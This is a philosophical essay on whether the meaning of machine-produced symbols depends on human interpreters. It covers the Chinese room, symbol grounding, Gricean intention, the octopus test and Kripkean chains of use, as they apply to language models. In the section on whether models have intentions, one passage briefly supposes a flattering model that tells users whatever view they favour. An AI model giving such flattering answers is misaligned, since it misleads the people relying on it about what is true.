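# Does Meaning Need Human Interpreters, or Can Machines Fix It Among Themselves?

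## The question and the terms it needs

Two programs look after the water pipes of a large building. One reads the pressure sensors, and when the readings fall in a certain way, it sends the other the one-word message "leak". The other program then closes a valve. No person reads the message. What makes the word "leak" in that exchange about escaping water? It might be the engineers who chose the word, or the English speakers they learned it from. It might be the sensors and the valve, or the way this message fits with the other messages the programs send. Or the word might not be about anything until a person reads it in the log.

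Philosophers of language and mind have long asked what makes a mark, a sound or a brain state stand for something else. Machines that talk to one another raise the narrower question of whether the answer must include human interpretation.

*Reference* is the relation between a word or internal state and the thing it picks out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) uses the example of the name "Barack Obama", which refers to a particular man. *Content* is what a word, sentence or internal state represents, including the conditions under which it is true or accurate. Two expressions can have the same reference but different contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) borrows an example from the logician W. V. Quine. If the animals with hearts are exactly the animals with kidneys, then "animal with a heart" and "animal with a kidney"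 pick out the same creatures. Yet someone can be sure that every animal with a heart has a heart and have no opinion about kidneys. The same problem arises with the pipes. If water escapes in this building exactly when the pressure drops by a fifth within a minute, the content of "leak" could be *water is escaping* or *the pressure has dropped by a fifth*, and the log of messages would be the same either way.

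Saying which of these contents the word has is different from explaining what gives it that content. The same encyclopedia entry compares an anthropologist who describes a community's table manners with one who asks how any group comes to be governed by one set of manners and not another. An *account of meaning-fixing* (philosophers say "metasemantics") is a theory of the facts that make a symbol mean what it does. Whether meaning needs human interpreters is a question for such an account.

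Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*, a term that has no special link with doing things on purpose. Thoughts, words, signposts and pictures all have it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* sets out the view that words and pictures seem to borrow theirs from minds, because a sound is a word only if a speaker or a community means something by it. *Derived meaning* is this borrowed kind, which a symbol has only because something else that already has meaning interprets, intends or designs it that way. *Intrinsic meaning* does not depend on an outside interpreter.

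The word "intrinsic" is slightly misleading because it suggests that meaning lies entirely within the symbol. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that intrinsic meaning in this sense may well depend on a system's surroundings and on how it came to be. For example, a photograph of Alan Turing, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, is of Turing because of how his face produced the image. A viewer's interpretation is a guess about what the picture is of, and a viewer who takes it for somebody else is mistaken. Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, deny that anything has intrinsic meaning, even human thoughts. *Grounding* is whatever connects a symbol or internal state to the things it is about.

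### The room and the dictionary

The idea that a machine's symbols mean nothing without a person to read them owes much of its force to two thought experiments. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines sitting in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. He can't read Chinese, so the characters are just squiggles to him. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its shapes to those of the first. They then pass in a third, with rules for which shapes to hand back. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and what he hands back answers. In time the rules get so good, and Searle so quick at following them, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program, he concludes that running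 a program is never enough for understanding.

Critics replied that the man is only one part of a larger system, which does understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that nothing in the system lies outside him. Other critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and motors. Searle replied that some of the squiggles would then come from the camera and others would move a leg, but the man inside would not know this and would only have more squiggles to shuffle. After more than four decades, philosophers still disagree about whether the argument is sound.

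The question about the pipes concerns meaning more than understanding. The slips of paper in the room have meaning all along for the people who write the questions and read the answers, even though the man does not grasp it. Searle goes further when he explains why the man understands nothing. He writes that the shapes by themselves symbolise nothing, and that whatever aboutness a computer seems to have is "solely in the minds" of the people who program and use it. In a later passage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says more generally that formal symbols have no meaning "except insofar as someone outside the system gives it to them".

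That is plainly true of a logician's notation on paper, which does nothing until someone assigns it an interpretation. But a running computer is a physical thing with causes and effects, and the philosopher David Chalmers parodied the inference from the notation to the computer. In his parody, recipes are only syntax, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and so nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe. The parody shows that the emptiness of symbols on paper can't settle whether a program that reads sensors and controls a valve has meaning, though it doesn't show that running programs do have meaning.

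Searle's outsider doesn't have to be human either. He grants intentionality to apes and dogs, and he treats it as an empirical question whether Martians with a different chemistry might have it too. His argument requires a mind with the right causal powers. Humans fill that role because they happen to write the programs and read the output.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) turned the Chinese room into a problem that people who build models of the mind could work on. He defines a symbol system as a set of tokens that a machine combines by explicit rules, using only their shapes, and that someone can systematically interpret. But the tokens are not about horses just because someone can interpret them that way. Harnad asks how the interpretation could belong to the system itself, instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

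Harnad's illustration is a Chinese dictionary with its definitions in Chinese. Someone learning Chinese as a second language from this book alone would look up one string of characters, find another, look that up, and keep going in circles. Harnad thinks this would be difficult but possible. Codebreakers and students of dead languages succeed at something very similar because they already have a first language and experience of the world, along with word counts and a fair idea of the likely subject matter. He thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the same book, and a machine that has only symbols is in a position close to this. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, concludes that at least some words must get their meaning in some way other than look-up.

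The first-language learner lacks both anyone who already knows what the words mean and any contact with what the words are about. The intuition that the learner is stuck does not establish which lack is responsible, so it is not an argument for a human anchor. Harnad blames the missing contact and proposes tying the elementary symbols to sensory detectors. In his view, a system that could then pick out and describe all the things its symbols stand for would have meanings of its own, whether or not anyone was reading them.

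In a footnote, Harnad adds that the whole of Chinese literature would help the learner no more than the dictionary. This was an aside in 1990, but learning from a whole literature is now a fairly good description of how engineers make a *language model*. They start with a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and a huge collection of text cut into *tokens* (words, parts of words and punctuation marks). The network turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector) and uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A training procedure compares this forecast with the token that follows and adjusts the network to make that token slightly more probable. After hundreds of billions of words, the network can continue almost any text. Developers then usually tune it on feedback. For example, people may compare two answers, and the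 training favours the one they prefer. Feedback can also be automatic, as when a program runs the model's code or checks a sum, and the training favours whatever passes.

At first sight, the change from symbols to vectors doesn't get us off the merry-go-round of symbols defined only by other symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this apparent predicament a "carousel of numbers", though they argue that training can connect the numbers to the world. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still raises the old objection against machines that use text, arguing that text is as ungrounded as any other symbol. But language models have changed one thing since Searle's day, because they mostly produce sentences that no particular person has ever written or thought. If the meaning of these sentences is derived, it can't come from an author in the ordinary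 way, as a photocopy's meaning does. It would have to come from the language at large, from the people who trained the model, or from whoever reads the result.

### Three claims about a human anchor

A *human interpretive anchor* is human interpretation regarded as what fixes a symbol's meaning or keeps it fixed. People who think meaning needs such an anchor could have different claims in mind. The *origin claim* is that meaning must start with humans. The *upkeep claim* is that meaning lasts only while humans go on interpreting. The *access claim* is that only comparison with human language can show what a symbol means. These claims are easy to confuse, but in fairly ordinary examples one can be true while another is false.

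A scribe records a debt of barley on a clay tablet. The last person who can read the script dies, and the tablet lies in the ground for three thousand years. If any meaning starts with humans, the tablet's does. If it remained a record of barley all that time, its meaning needed no upkeep. A defender of the upkeep claim has to hold that the tablet stopped meaning anything when its last reader died and started meaning something again when an archaeologist deciphered the script. This isn't absurd, since a coin stops being money when nobody will accept it. But the archaeologist seems to be discovering what the tablet means, and could get it wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the archaeologist's reading gives the tablet its meaning.

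Proper names give weaker support for the same conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the most popular theory of names among those that reject the idea that names abbreviate descriptions. On this theory, someone names a thing, usually while looking at it, and later speakers pick up the name from one another. They need not be able to identify the thing or the people they got the name from, so the name will still refer to the thing after everyone present at the naming has died. The later speakers are also people, so the example leaves open whether a machine could take their place.

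A meaning that originates among machines may also need human upkeep. Suppose the two programs at the pipes had no English and settled by trial and error on the signal "k7" for leaks. Someone replaces the sensors, and over some months the programs begin to send "k7" for any drop in pressure, including the harmless drop when everybody showers at seven. An engineer who has been watching notices and corrects them. Only this human checking keeps "k7" tied to leaks.

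That is a modest sort of human upkeep, and one can look for evidence of it by measuring how far signals drift when nobody intervenes. On a stricter version, a symbol means something only while some human interprets it or is ready to. This version implies part of the origin claim, because "k7" would have meant nothing until the engineer came. Measuring drift could not establish the strict version, since on that version even a signal whose use never changed would be meaningless with nobody there to read it.

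The access claim is about knowledge. Suppose "k7" means that water is escaping, and gets this meaning from the signal's role between sensor and valve. To learn this, an engineer has to watch when the signal occurs and then find English words that fit, much as Harnad's codebreakers rely on their first language. Humans may have no other way to learn what "k7" means. The access claim would then be true, at least for humans, even though "k7" didn't depend on English for its meaning. Inferring either of the other claims from this one requires a further premise, that a symbol has no meaning beyond what a comparison with human language could reveal, and that premise needs its own argument.

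### Two test cases

Present-day language models are poor test cases for deciding among these claims, because people write their training text, rate many of their answers and read much of their output. Two imagined cases remove these human contributions separately.

In one case, machines that learned from human text go on exchanging messages after all humans are gone. The power stays on, pipes still burst from time to time, the message "leak" still passes between the programs, and the valve still closes. The machines' words meet the origin claim's requirement, since every one of them came from people. But human upkeep has ended. If the strict upkeep claim is right, "leak" lost its meaning when the last person died, although the water, the programs and the wording of the log stayed the same. The libraries survive, so a machine can still compare a doubtful word with millions of human sentences.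 Anyone who holds the access claim has to decide whether that comparison requires human language or human beings.

In the other case, machines that never had any human data, such as text, labels or ratings, invent signals. They have to act together to keep water in the pipes, and after many failures they come to use "k7" and a few dozen similar signals, none of which derives from a human word. If "k7" nevertheless means that water is escaping, the origin claim in its plain form is false.

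One could object that "k7" may get its meaning from the purpose of whoever built the machines and decided that saving water counts as success, as a signpost gets its meaning from the council that put it up. One can answer this by changing the case so that no one chose the goal either, and programs that lose too much water stop running and imperfect copies of the survivors replace them. But even with a builder, the comparison to a signpost is loose, because the council knows what its signpost means, while the builder chose a goal and may never learn that the signal "k7" exists.

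## Meaning from speakers' intentions

On one intuitive view, words mean something because speakers mean something by them. Grice (1957) gave this view its best-known form in *Meaning*, which begins with two uses of the verb "mean". Certain spots mean measles, and three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full. If the patient doesn't have measles, the spots didn't mean measles, but the rings still mean that the bus is full even if the conductor rang by mistake. Grice calls the first kind of meaning natural and the second non-natural. In the building with the water pipes, a drop in pressure means a leak in the natural sense. The message "leak" seems closer to the bell, because a program can send it when no water is escaping.

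On Grice's account, the conductor intends his audience to believe something partly because they recognise that he intends it. Intending to make somebody believe something isn't enough. A man who leaves an enemy's handkerchief near the scene of a murder wants the detective to believe that the enemy did it, but he hasn't told the detective anything. Letting the audience see the intention isn't enough either. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead and is happy for her to know that he intends it, but he has shown her this rather than told her. Grice explains the difference by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X would make Mr X suspicious even if he came across it by accident. Mr X would learn something from a drawing of the same scene only if he thought the artist was trying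 to inform him and wasn't just doodling.

On Grice's definition, a speaker means something when he intends his utterance to affect an audience through their recognition of that intention. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), a driver flashes her headlights at an oncoming motorist whose own lights are off. She intends him to believe that his lights are off, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it partly because he recognises her intention.

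That last condition may be too strong. Rachel can't remember an acquaintance's name, and Roger says "Rose", knowing that the sound alone will jog her memory. He surely means that the woman's name is Rose, but Rachel doesn't need to think about his intentions. Grice later changed the intended effect so that the hearer only has to think that the speaker believes something. Stephen Schiffer, another philosopher of language, dropped the last condition.

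All this concerns what a speaker means on one occasion. Grice first suggested, tentatively, that what a sentence means in general depends on what people intend to bring about with it. His later work ties sentence meaning to patterns in what speakers mean, but no longer tries to explain it by intentions alone. He also did not think that speakers form elaborate plans. We assume that people intend what their words normally convey, and in doubtful cases we look at what else they are doing. If a man shouts for a pump at a fire, for example, we take him to want a fire pump rather than a bicycle pump.

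One of Grice's examples is very close to the case of the pipes. A traffic light's change to red means that the traffic is to stop, though it would be odd to say that the town council meant this by the change. Still, he writes without elaborating, "there seems to be some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". The dispute about language models is largely over whether meaning requires such a reference and, if so, whose intentions would suffice.

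### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the intention view to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, and most of these intents are about things outside language. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and message each other through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen either island and knows no English, but it excels at detecting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

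The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can get by with the kind of praise B gave other inventions. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would now fail, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. It has only had access to the form of the messages, and they argue that form alone isn't enough to work out what a speaker intends. On their account, the earlier conversation seemed to make sense because A read meaning into the octopus's replies.

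Later language models answer this kind of question routinely. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, quote the journalist Ezra Klein, who needed a camp for his children on two days when the usual ones were closed. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, gave him almost a dozen options, all of them real, and he enrolled the children in one. A defender of the octopus argument can point out that a modern model has read a great deal about bears and sticks, while the octopus had only two people's chat. But then the octopus failed because it had too little text, and Bender and Koller meant to show that no amount of text would be enough.

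The success of later models doesn't refute their definition, though. If meaning requires communicative intent, good advice about a bear could still be meaningless, and no performance test could show otherwise. The argument for the definition therefore has to rest on something other than performance.

### An argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from two premises. The first is that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has intentions of a certain kind. The second is that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. It follows that everything a language model writes, including its correct answers, is strictly speaking meaningless.

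The argument for the premise about intentions starts with ambiguous words. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they understandably think she means the equipment, and on that reading her sentence is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If that is right, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners couldn't reasonably have interpreted her that way.

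They find the same dependence in pronouns and adjectives. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. If Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general.

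In these examples the intention only selects among a word's standing meanings or known uses, so someone could accept every example and still say that an unambiguous word needs no intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore extend the argument to all words. A string of letters has no meaning in itself, and it would mean different things in infinitely many possible languages. Conventions single out one meaning, but they are arbitrary and vary from place to place, and people can communicate only if they converge on the same ones. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the speaker's intention determines which conventions govern a particular utterance. If Sita says "There is something in the boot", she is talking about footwear in Canadian English and possibly about the back of a car in British English, and her intention settles which English she is speaking. But among Canadians in Toronto she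 can't use the sentence to talk about the car, because she has no reason to think that they would understand her.

This extension is weaker than the argument about the bat. The boot example shows that *something* must tie an utterance to one set of conventions. An intention could do this, but so could the place where the speaker learned the word. A Canadian child who has never come across the British use doesn't seem to need an intention to rule it out.

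Hattiangadi and Schoubye partly answer this objection by allowing the attitudes they require to be implicit. Sita has an implicit belief about what "bat" means if she has a concept that corresponds to the word, and an implicit intention if a thought containing that concept leads her to speak. She doesn't have to think about conventions, so a child can meet these conditions. But weaker conditions also make it harder to be sure that a machine has no intentions, so the question now depends largely on what happens inside a language model.

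They give several reasons for thinking that language models lack the right kind of intention. The software that cuts text into tokens does so by how often strings of letters occur, so "Jackson" may be split into "Ja", "ck" and "son", which are not units of meaning. It encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word refers to the animal or to cricket equipment. The network works only on vectors, and engineers use the same kind of network on proteins and brain scans, so nothing in the network identifies its data as language. Because the network is trained to predict tokens, they conclude that if it has any implicit intention, it is to predict a token.

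They contrast this with someone asking Sita the way from Jackson Heights to New York University. She remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street, and this belief leads her to say so. On their account, a language model has no memories of trains or neighbourhoods, only of which tokens tend to occur together.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to explain why the outputs still seem to mean something and how people can learn from them. An ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trail that looks like writing. If the trail looks like the sentence about the bat, Sita will read it as a sentence even if she saw the ant make it. She is in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what she finds *ersatz meaning*, and they think that people read language models' outputs in the same way. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot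 whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. There is no fact about what "bat" means in that reply. But the reply is relevant and true only if "bat" is read as the animal, so a reader who wants to learn something will read it that way and end up with a true belief.

The explanation accounts for the reader's side of the exchange but has more trouble with the model's. An ant's trail that answered the question would be an extraordinary coincidence, whereas a language model answers such questions routinely. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that the model tracks statistical patterns left by people who did mean something. But they would then concede a systematic connection between the output and meaningful human speech, and several of their opponents think that such a connection is all that meaning requires.

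### Do words need an intention behind them?

Stone and Stojnić describe the problem as a conflict among three claims: chatbots produce meaningful language, meaningful language requires communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim, while Stone and Stojnić reject the second, which they think is false of people too.

Their evidence comes from speakers' mistakes. A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae accidentally says "rats". She has said something false about rats and loses the point, although she never intended to use the word. In another example, a doctor wants Mary, who he thinks is in Room 9, to have her medicine at six. He looks at his watch, which stopped an hour ago at four, points at Room 9 and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." Mary has swapped rooms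 with Jane, so Jane gets the medicine at seven. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, because his words had a meaning that he didn't intend.

Stone and Stojnić can also explain the verdict on Sita, which seems to contradict this because her intention prevailed over her listeners' reading. On their view, the word a person utters depends on which entry in her mental vocabulary the machinery of speech has selected. In Sita's case, that was the word for the animal, which was also the word she intended. In a slip of the tongue, the selected word differs from the intended one, and the selected word counts. If they are right, Sita's case is no evidence that her intention, rather than this selection, determined which word she uttered.

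Stone and Stojnić also deny that speakers' intentions determine what pronouns refer to. Most people hear a mistake in "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her," because the parallel between the clauses makes "her" refer to Reagan. The sentence still sounds wrong after the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher. If the speaker's intention determined the referent, listeners would easily understand "her" as Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić conclude that rules of the language determine the pronoun's referent, given the structure of the discourse. However, some sentences can have more than one such structure, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that the speaker's intention determines which one applies.

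Slips are also exceptions, made by speakers who usually mean what they say, so they don't show that something with no intentions at all could produce meaningful words. Stone and Stojnić reply by comparing a chatbot to a chess program. The program's outputs are chess moves because its designers made it act in accordance with the rules, and it needn't follow them intentionally. In the same way, a chatbot can produce English without taking part in the conventions of English, which on David Lewis's account require people to coordinate intentionally. This explains how a machine could use an existing language, but it doesn't explain how a language could begin without anyone who intends anything.

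Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, reaches a similar conclusion using the philosopher J. L. Austin's notion of a *phatic act*, which is uttering words as belonging to a certain vocabulary and grammar. Green can say "Mbwa anabweka", a Swahili sentence about a dog barking, without knowing what it means, as long as he is sensitive to its being a noun followed by a verb. The sentence keeps its ordinary meaning and may even be true. Dust that settles into the same shapes contains no words, because grammar had no part in how the shapes arose. Language models are demonstrably sensitive to grammar, so in Green's view they perform phatic acts, and their words have their usual meaning. He was replying to Steffen Koch, who reaches much the same conclusion by appealing to chains of use. Green argues that Bender and her colleagues commit a fallacy in their 2021 paper on "stochastic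 parrots" when they infer from a machine's lack of communicative intent that its text has no meaning. It follows only that the machine doesn't mean anything *by* the text.

The distinction is sound, but the Swahili example doesn't quite support the conclusion. It shows that a speaker need not understand the words, but it doesn't show that no intention is necessary. Green presumably intends to utter a Swahili sentence, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a speaker can rely on other people's meanings by deferring to them. Green also leaves some interpretation to readers. "The metal is not warm enough" has a definite meaning only once it is clear whether the topic is dinner or ironwork, and he suggests that a chatbot's human partners can settle such questions.

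### Borrowing the designers' intentions

Another response accepts that meaning needs a purpose somewhere and finds it in the people who build the machine. Wheeler defends this view in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an e-mail account. When their bank's computer sends a "Message for SAMUEL", the name refers to only one of them, though nobody at the bank has either man in mind. The form Wheeler filled in, together with the standing intentions of the bank and its customers, determines which one. A name in ChatGPT's output has a less direct connection to people's intentions. But a thermostat that displays the temperature displays a truth because someone designed it to, and Wheeler thinks people designed ChatGPT to answer questions with true sentences. In his view, an exact duplicate that came together by accident, without designers or human text,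 would state no truths.

Stone and Stojnić doubt that designers' intentions can determine what a chatbot's words refer to in each conversation. In older systems that turned weather data into forecasts, engineers decided which words should express which facts. Nobody has decided what "those pieces" should refer to when a chatbot uses the phrase mid-conversation. Wheeler can answer that a general intention to produce true English is enough. But then the designers supply only the purpose, and English determines what would make each sentence true.

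Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the related idea that a model's text derives its meaning from human originals, as a photocopy does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a copy has meaning only if the copying preserves it. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar and word statistics of English but entirely different meanings. A network trained on its texts would end up with the same weights and produce the same strings as one trained on English, so its outputs aren't sensitive to meaning. But a photocopier would also produce the same sheets in both communities, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning, so this insensitivity can't be what deprives the model's text of derived meaning. The better objection is that a model writes new sentences, so it is less clear what it has preserved.

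### Do language models have intentions?

In a language model, "bat" has a single vector only where the text enters the network. This weakens the case against intentions in these models, which rests partly on the claim that the word has one vector. As Stone and Stojnić explain, later layers adjust each vector to fit the surrounding words. Early in training, the vectors for different occurrences of "racket" differ more or less at random. Learning to predict what comes next pushes the vectors for occurrences near "tennis" and "serve" one way and those near "din" and "banging" another. Researchers have found good evidence that trained models separate word senses this way. So when a model that has been writing about caves uses "bat", it has, in some sense, selected the animal.

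There is also evidence that models represent other people's intentions. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) used a simple statistical probe to search the internal states of six models for what a sender wanted. The probe distinguished people who shared a piece of work hoping for recognition from those who wanted an evaluation, regardless of the surface wording, but three of the six models did not act on this information by default. The result counts against the idea that models carry information only about tokens, though a model could represent a user's intention without having intentions of its own.

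Whether models have intentions of their own depends on what an intention is. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a state to bring about or rankings of such states. By these definitions, many AI systems have both. The paper also cites an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that beliefs might well help a model predict text, so whether a model has them would be largely an empirical question. If so, training a model to predict text doesn't prove that it lacks beliefs.

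*AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, programs that are built around a language model and store their plans and observations as written sentences. It concludes that a wide range of theories allow such agents to have beliefs and desires, and remarks that their language of thought is English. This won't persuade Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because a stored sentence such as "the valve is shut" can guide what the program does, but it is a belief *that the valve is shut* only if the sentence already means that, which is the point in dispute.

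Lederman and Mahowald offer evidence that doesn't assume this. When GPT-4 was asked to invent a name for a real historical figure and describe the person, it wrote about a "Marion Starlight" who played a leading part in the French Revolution and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, and since it was new, the model can't have copied its reference from anyone. If a system has whatever beliefs and intentions best explain its behaviour, as some think, this is evidence that the model intended to refer to him. Stone and Stojnić answer that someone who wrote the same description while confusing Robespierre with another revolutionary, Paul Barras, would still have written about Robespierre, so the reference doesn't reveal an intention.

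They have their own reasons to doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions. Training scores a whole text in its context, and nothing guarantees that texts expressing one proposition consistently score higher. A flattering model might answer a user who favours P with "Yes, it's P" when P is right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality people attribute to them. These are reasons to doubt that chatbots have Grice's demanding kind of intention, which the speaker means the audience to recognise. They are weaker reasons to doubt that chatbots have the implicit kind that Hattiangadi and Schoubye say is sufficient, and a system that selects a sense of "bat" from its context and writes accordingly already has something rather like it.

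### The intention view and the two test cases

The machines that learned from human text could go on sending the message "leak" after humans die out. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about them, the message was already meaningless while people were alive, and extinction removes only the readers who pretended otherwise. If Wheeler is right, the designers supplied the intentions in advance, and the message can still be true or false, as a thermostat's display can in an empty house. Either way, extinction doesn't change what the word means. Grice's definition requires a speaker who intends to affect an audience, but it doesn't require humans to keep reading, just as a letter keeps its meaning if the addressee dies before it arrives.

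Machines that never had human data can't borrow meaning from human intentions so easily. Their builder may have intended them to save water, but nobody intended anything by "k7". If the signal has meaning on this view, the intentions must belong to the machines. Grice imagines a person who can't help blushing whenever he recognises a certain grunt and the wish behind it. He denies that the grunt means anything, because recognising the wish has to give the audience a reason to respond, and here it only causes the blush. A small network that shuts a valve whenever "k7" arrives is like the blusher. Grice's account fits much better when one agent sends "k7" to inform another, and the second weighs the report and may disbelieve it.

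The definition doesn't require such an agent to be human. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objections concern how present language models break up text, process it and learn from it, so they might not apply to a machine built differently. The intention view requires an agent with intentions. To conclude that meaning depends on humans, one would also have to show that only humans can have intentions, or that every other agent gets its intentions from us.

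## Meaning from chains of use

People often refer to things they know almost nothing about. Saul Kripke built an account of names on this fact in *Naming and Necessity* (1980, from lectures given in 1970), arguing against the view that a name refers to whatever fits the description, or most of the descriptions, that a speaker associates with it. Someone may know only that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist. That description fits Murray Gell-Mann just as well, and the speaker couldn't tell the two men apart, yet he still refers to Feynman when he uses Feynman's name.

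According to Kripke, a man in the marketplace can refer to Feynman because a chain of speakers links his use of the name back to Feynman. Feynman's parents named him and talked about him to their friends, and eventually the name reached the man, who needn't remember where he heard it.

A description can start such a chain. The London police used "Jack the Ripper" for whichever man had committed most of a series of murders. Kripke supposes that the astronomer Leverrier named Neptune before anyone had seen it, identifying it as the planet disturbing the orbits of certain other planets. The description picks out the planet but does not become the meaning of the name. If something had knocked Neptune off course a million years earlier, it might never have disturbed those orbits, but it would still have been Neptune.

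Kripke thinks that words such as "gold" work in much the same way. He imagines people giving the name "gold" to the substance that all, or almost all, of the items in front of them are made of. The word still refers to gold if a few of the items are fool's gold. People who have never seen gold can then learn the word from others, and chemists can discover that gold is the element with atomic number 79 without changing what the word means.

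Putnam made a similar point about "water". He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have held the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids that each community had been using it for. This is *externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, which the speaker may not know.

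What a speaker's word refers to can depend partly on other people. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches even though she couldn't recognise one. She relies on the few experts who can tell the trees apart, an arrangement Putnam called the division of linguistic labour.

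In Putnam's original example, an ant with no such connection to Winston Churchill leaves a track in the sand that happens to look like a caricature of him. The ant has never seen Churchill and isn't drawing anybody, so the likeness alone doesn't make the track a picture of him. The written name "Winston Churchill" looks nothing like the man but does refer to him. Resemblance is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for reference. But the ant lacks both intentions and a history that connects it with Churchill, so the example doesn't show which of these reference requires.

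### Do language models join the chain?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, think that what a word refers to depends mostly on the history of its use. In their example, ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" while a friend called Luke texts the same sentence. Kurt Gödel proved this, but Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it was wrong. His message is still about Peano, which is why it is false. Since Luke knows nothing of substance about Peano, knowledge can't be what distinguishes him from the ants. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the difference is that he belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano.

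They then suppose that a language model learns from the same sentence and repeats it. A sceptic will object that the model has only received strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings have a history, because people had been using "Peano" to refer to Peano long before the sentence became training data. The model can't trace that history, but neither can Luke. The important question is therefore whether the model belongs to the community. They leave this open, though they find the usual reasons for excluding it unconvincing. If members must be able to draw ordinary inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", a language model should be well placed to learn them.

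The last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. Izzy gradually learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that he can refer to Peano. But Izzy has a human brain and presumably means something by his messages. His case is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference, but someone can accept that and still think language models lack the necessary intentions.

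### Borrowing a name without intending to

Kripke requires that a person who learns a name intend to use it with the same reference as whoever he got it from. He adds this condition because someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor, even though the chain he got the name from leads back to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this condition against Mandelkern and Linzen, who answer that such an intention would have to be very slight, since small children manage to refer.

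Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a language model can do without the intention. He assumes, in line with what he takes to be a broad consensus, that models have no mental states, at least not in the sense in which people have them. People usually say a name without any thought about preserving its reference, so he holds that later uses require only that the speaker *not* intend to depart from the established use. A machine without intentions satisfies that automatically. Learning the name in the first place requires more, because something has to make the learner's future use continue the earlier use. In people, an intention to conform does this. In a language model, Koch thinks, training does it, because engineers build the model to apply words as its training texts apply them. (What counts as applying a word in the same way is a hard question in itself, which Kripke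 took up in his work on rule-following.)

Koch adds that Kripke's condition was meant to exclude cases like the aardvark, and that the design of a language model makes them impossible. This isn't quite right, because a model will write a story about an aardvark called Napoleon if a user asks for one. Koch could answer that human texts also reuse names, and that the model has learned when they do so. But then training preserves several ways of using the name, and context has to determine which chain a particular use belongs to.

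In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler objects that Koch misunderstands training. Someone who counts how often "and" occurs in books by Kant and A. J. Ayer is using the books as data, and what Kant meant doesn't affect the count. Wheeler thinks that training uses people's writing in the same way and so doesn't make the model a new link in the chain. He supports this partly with ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence because that account is just more generated text.

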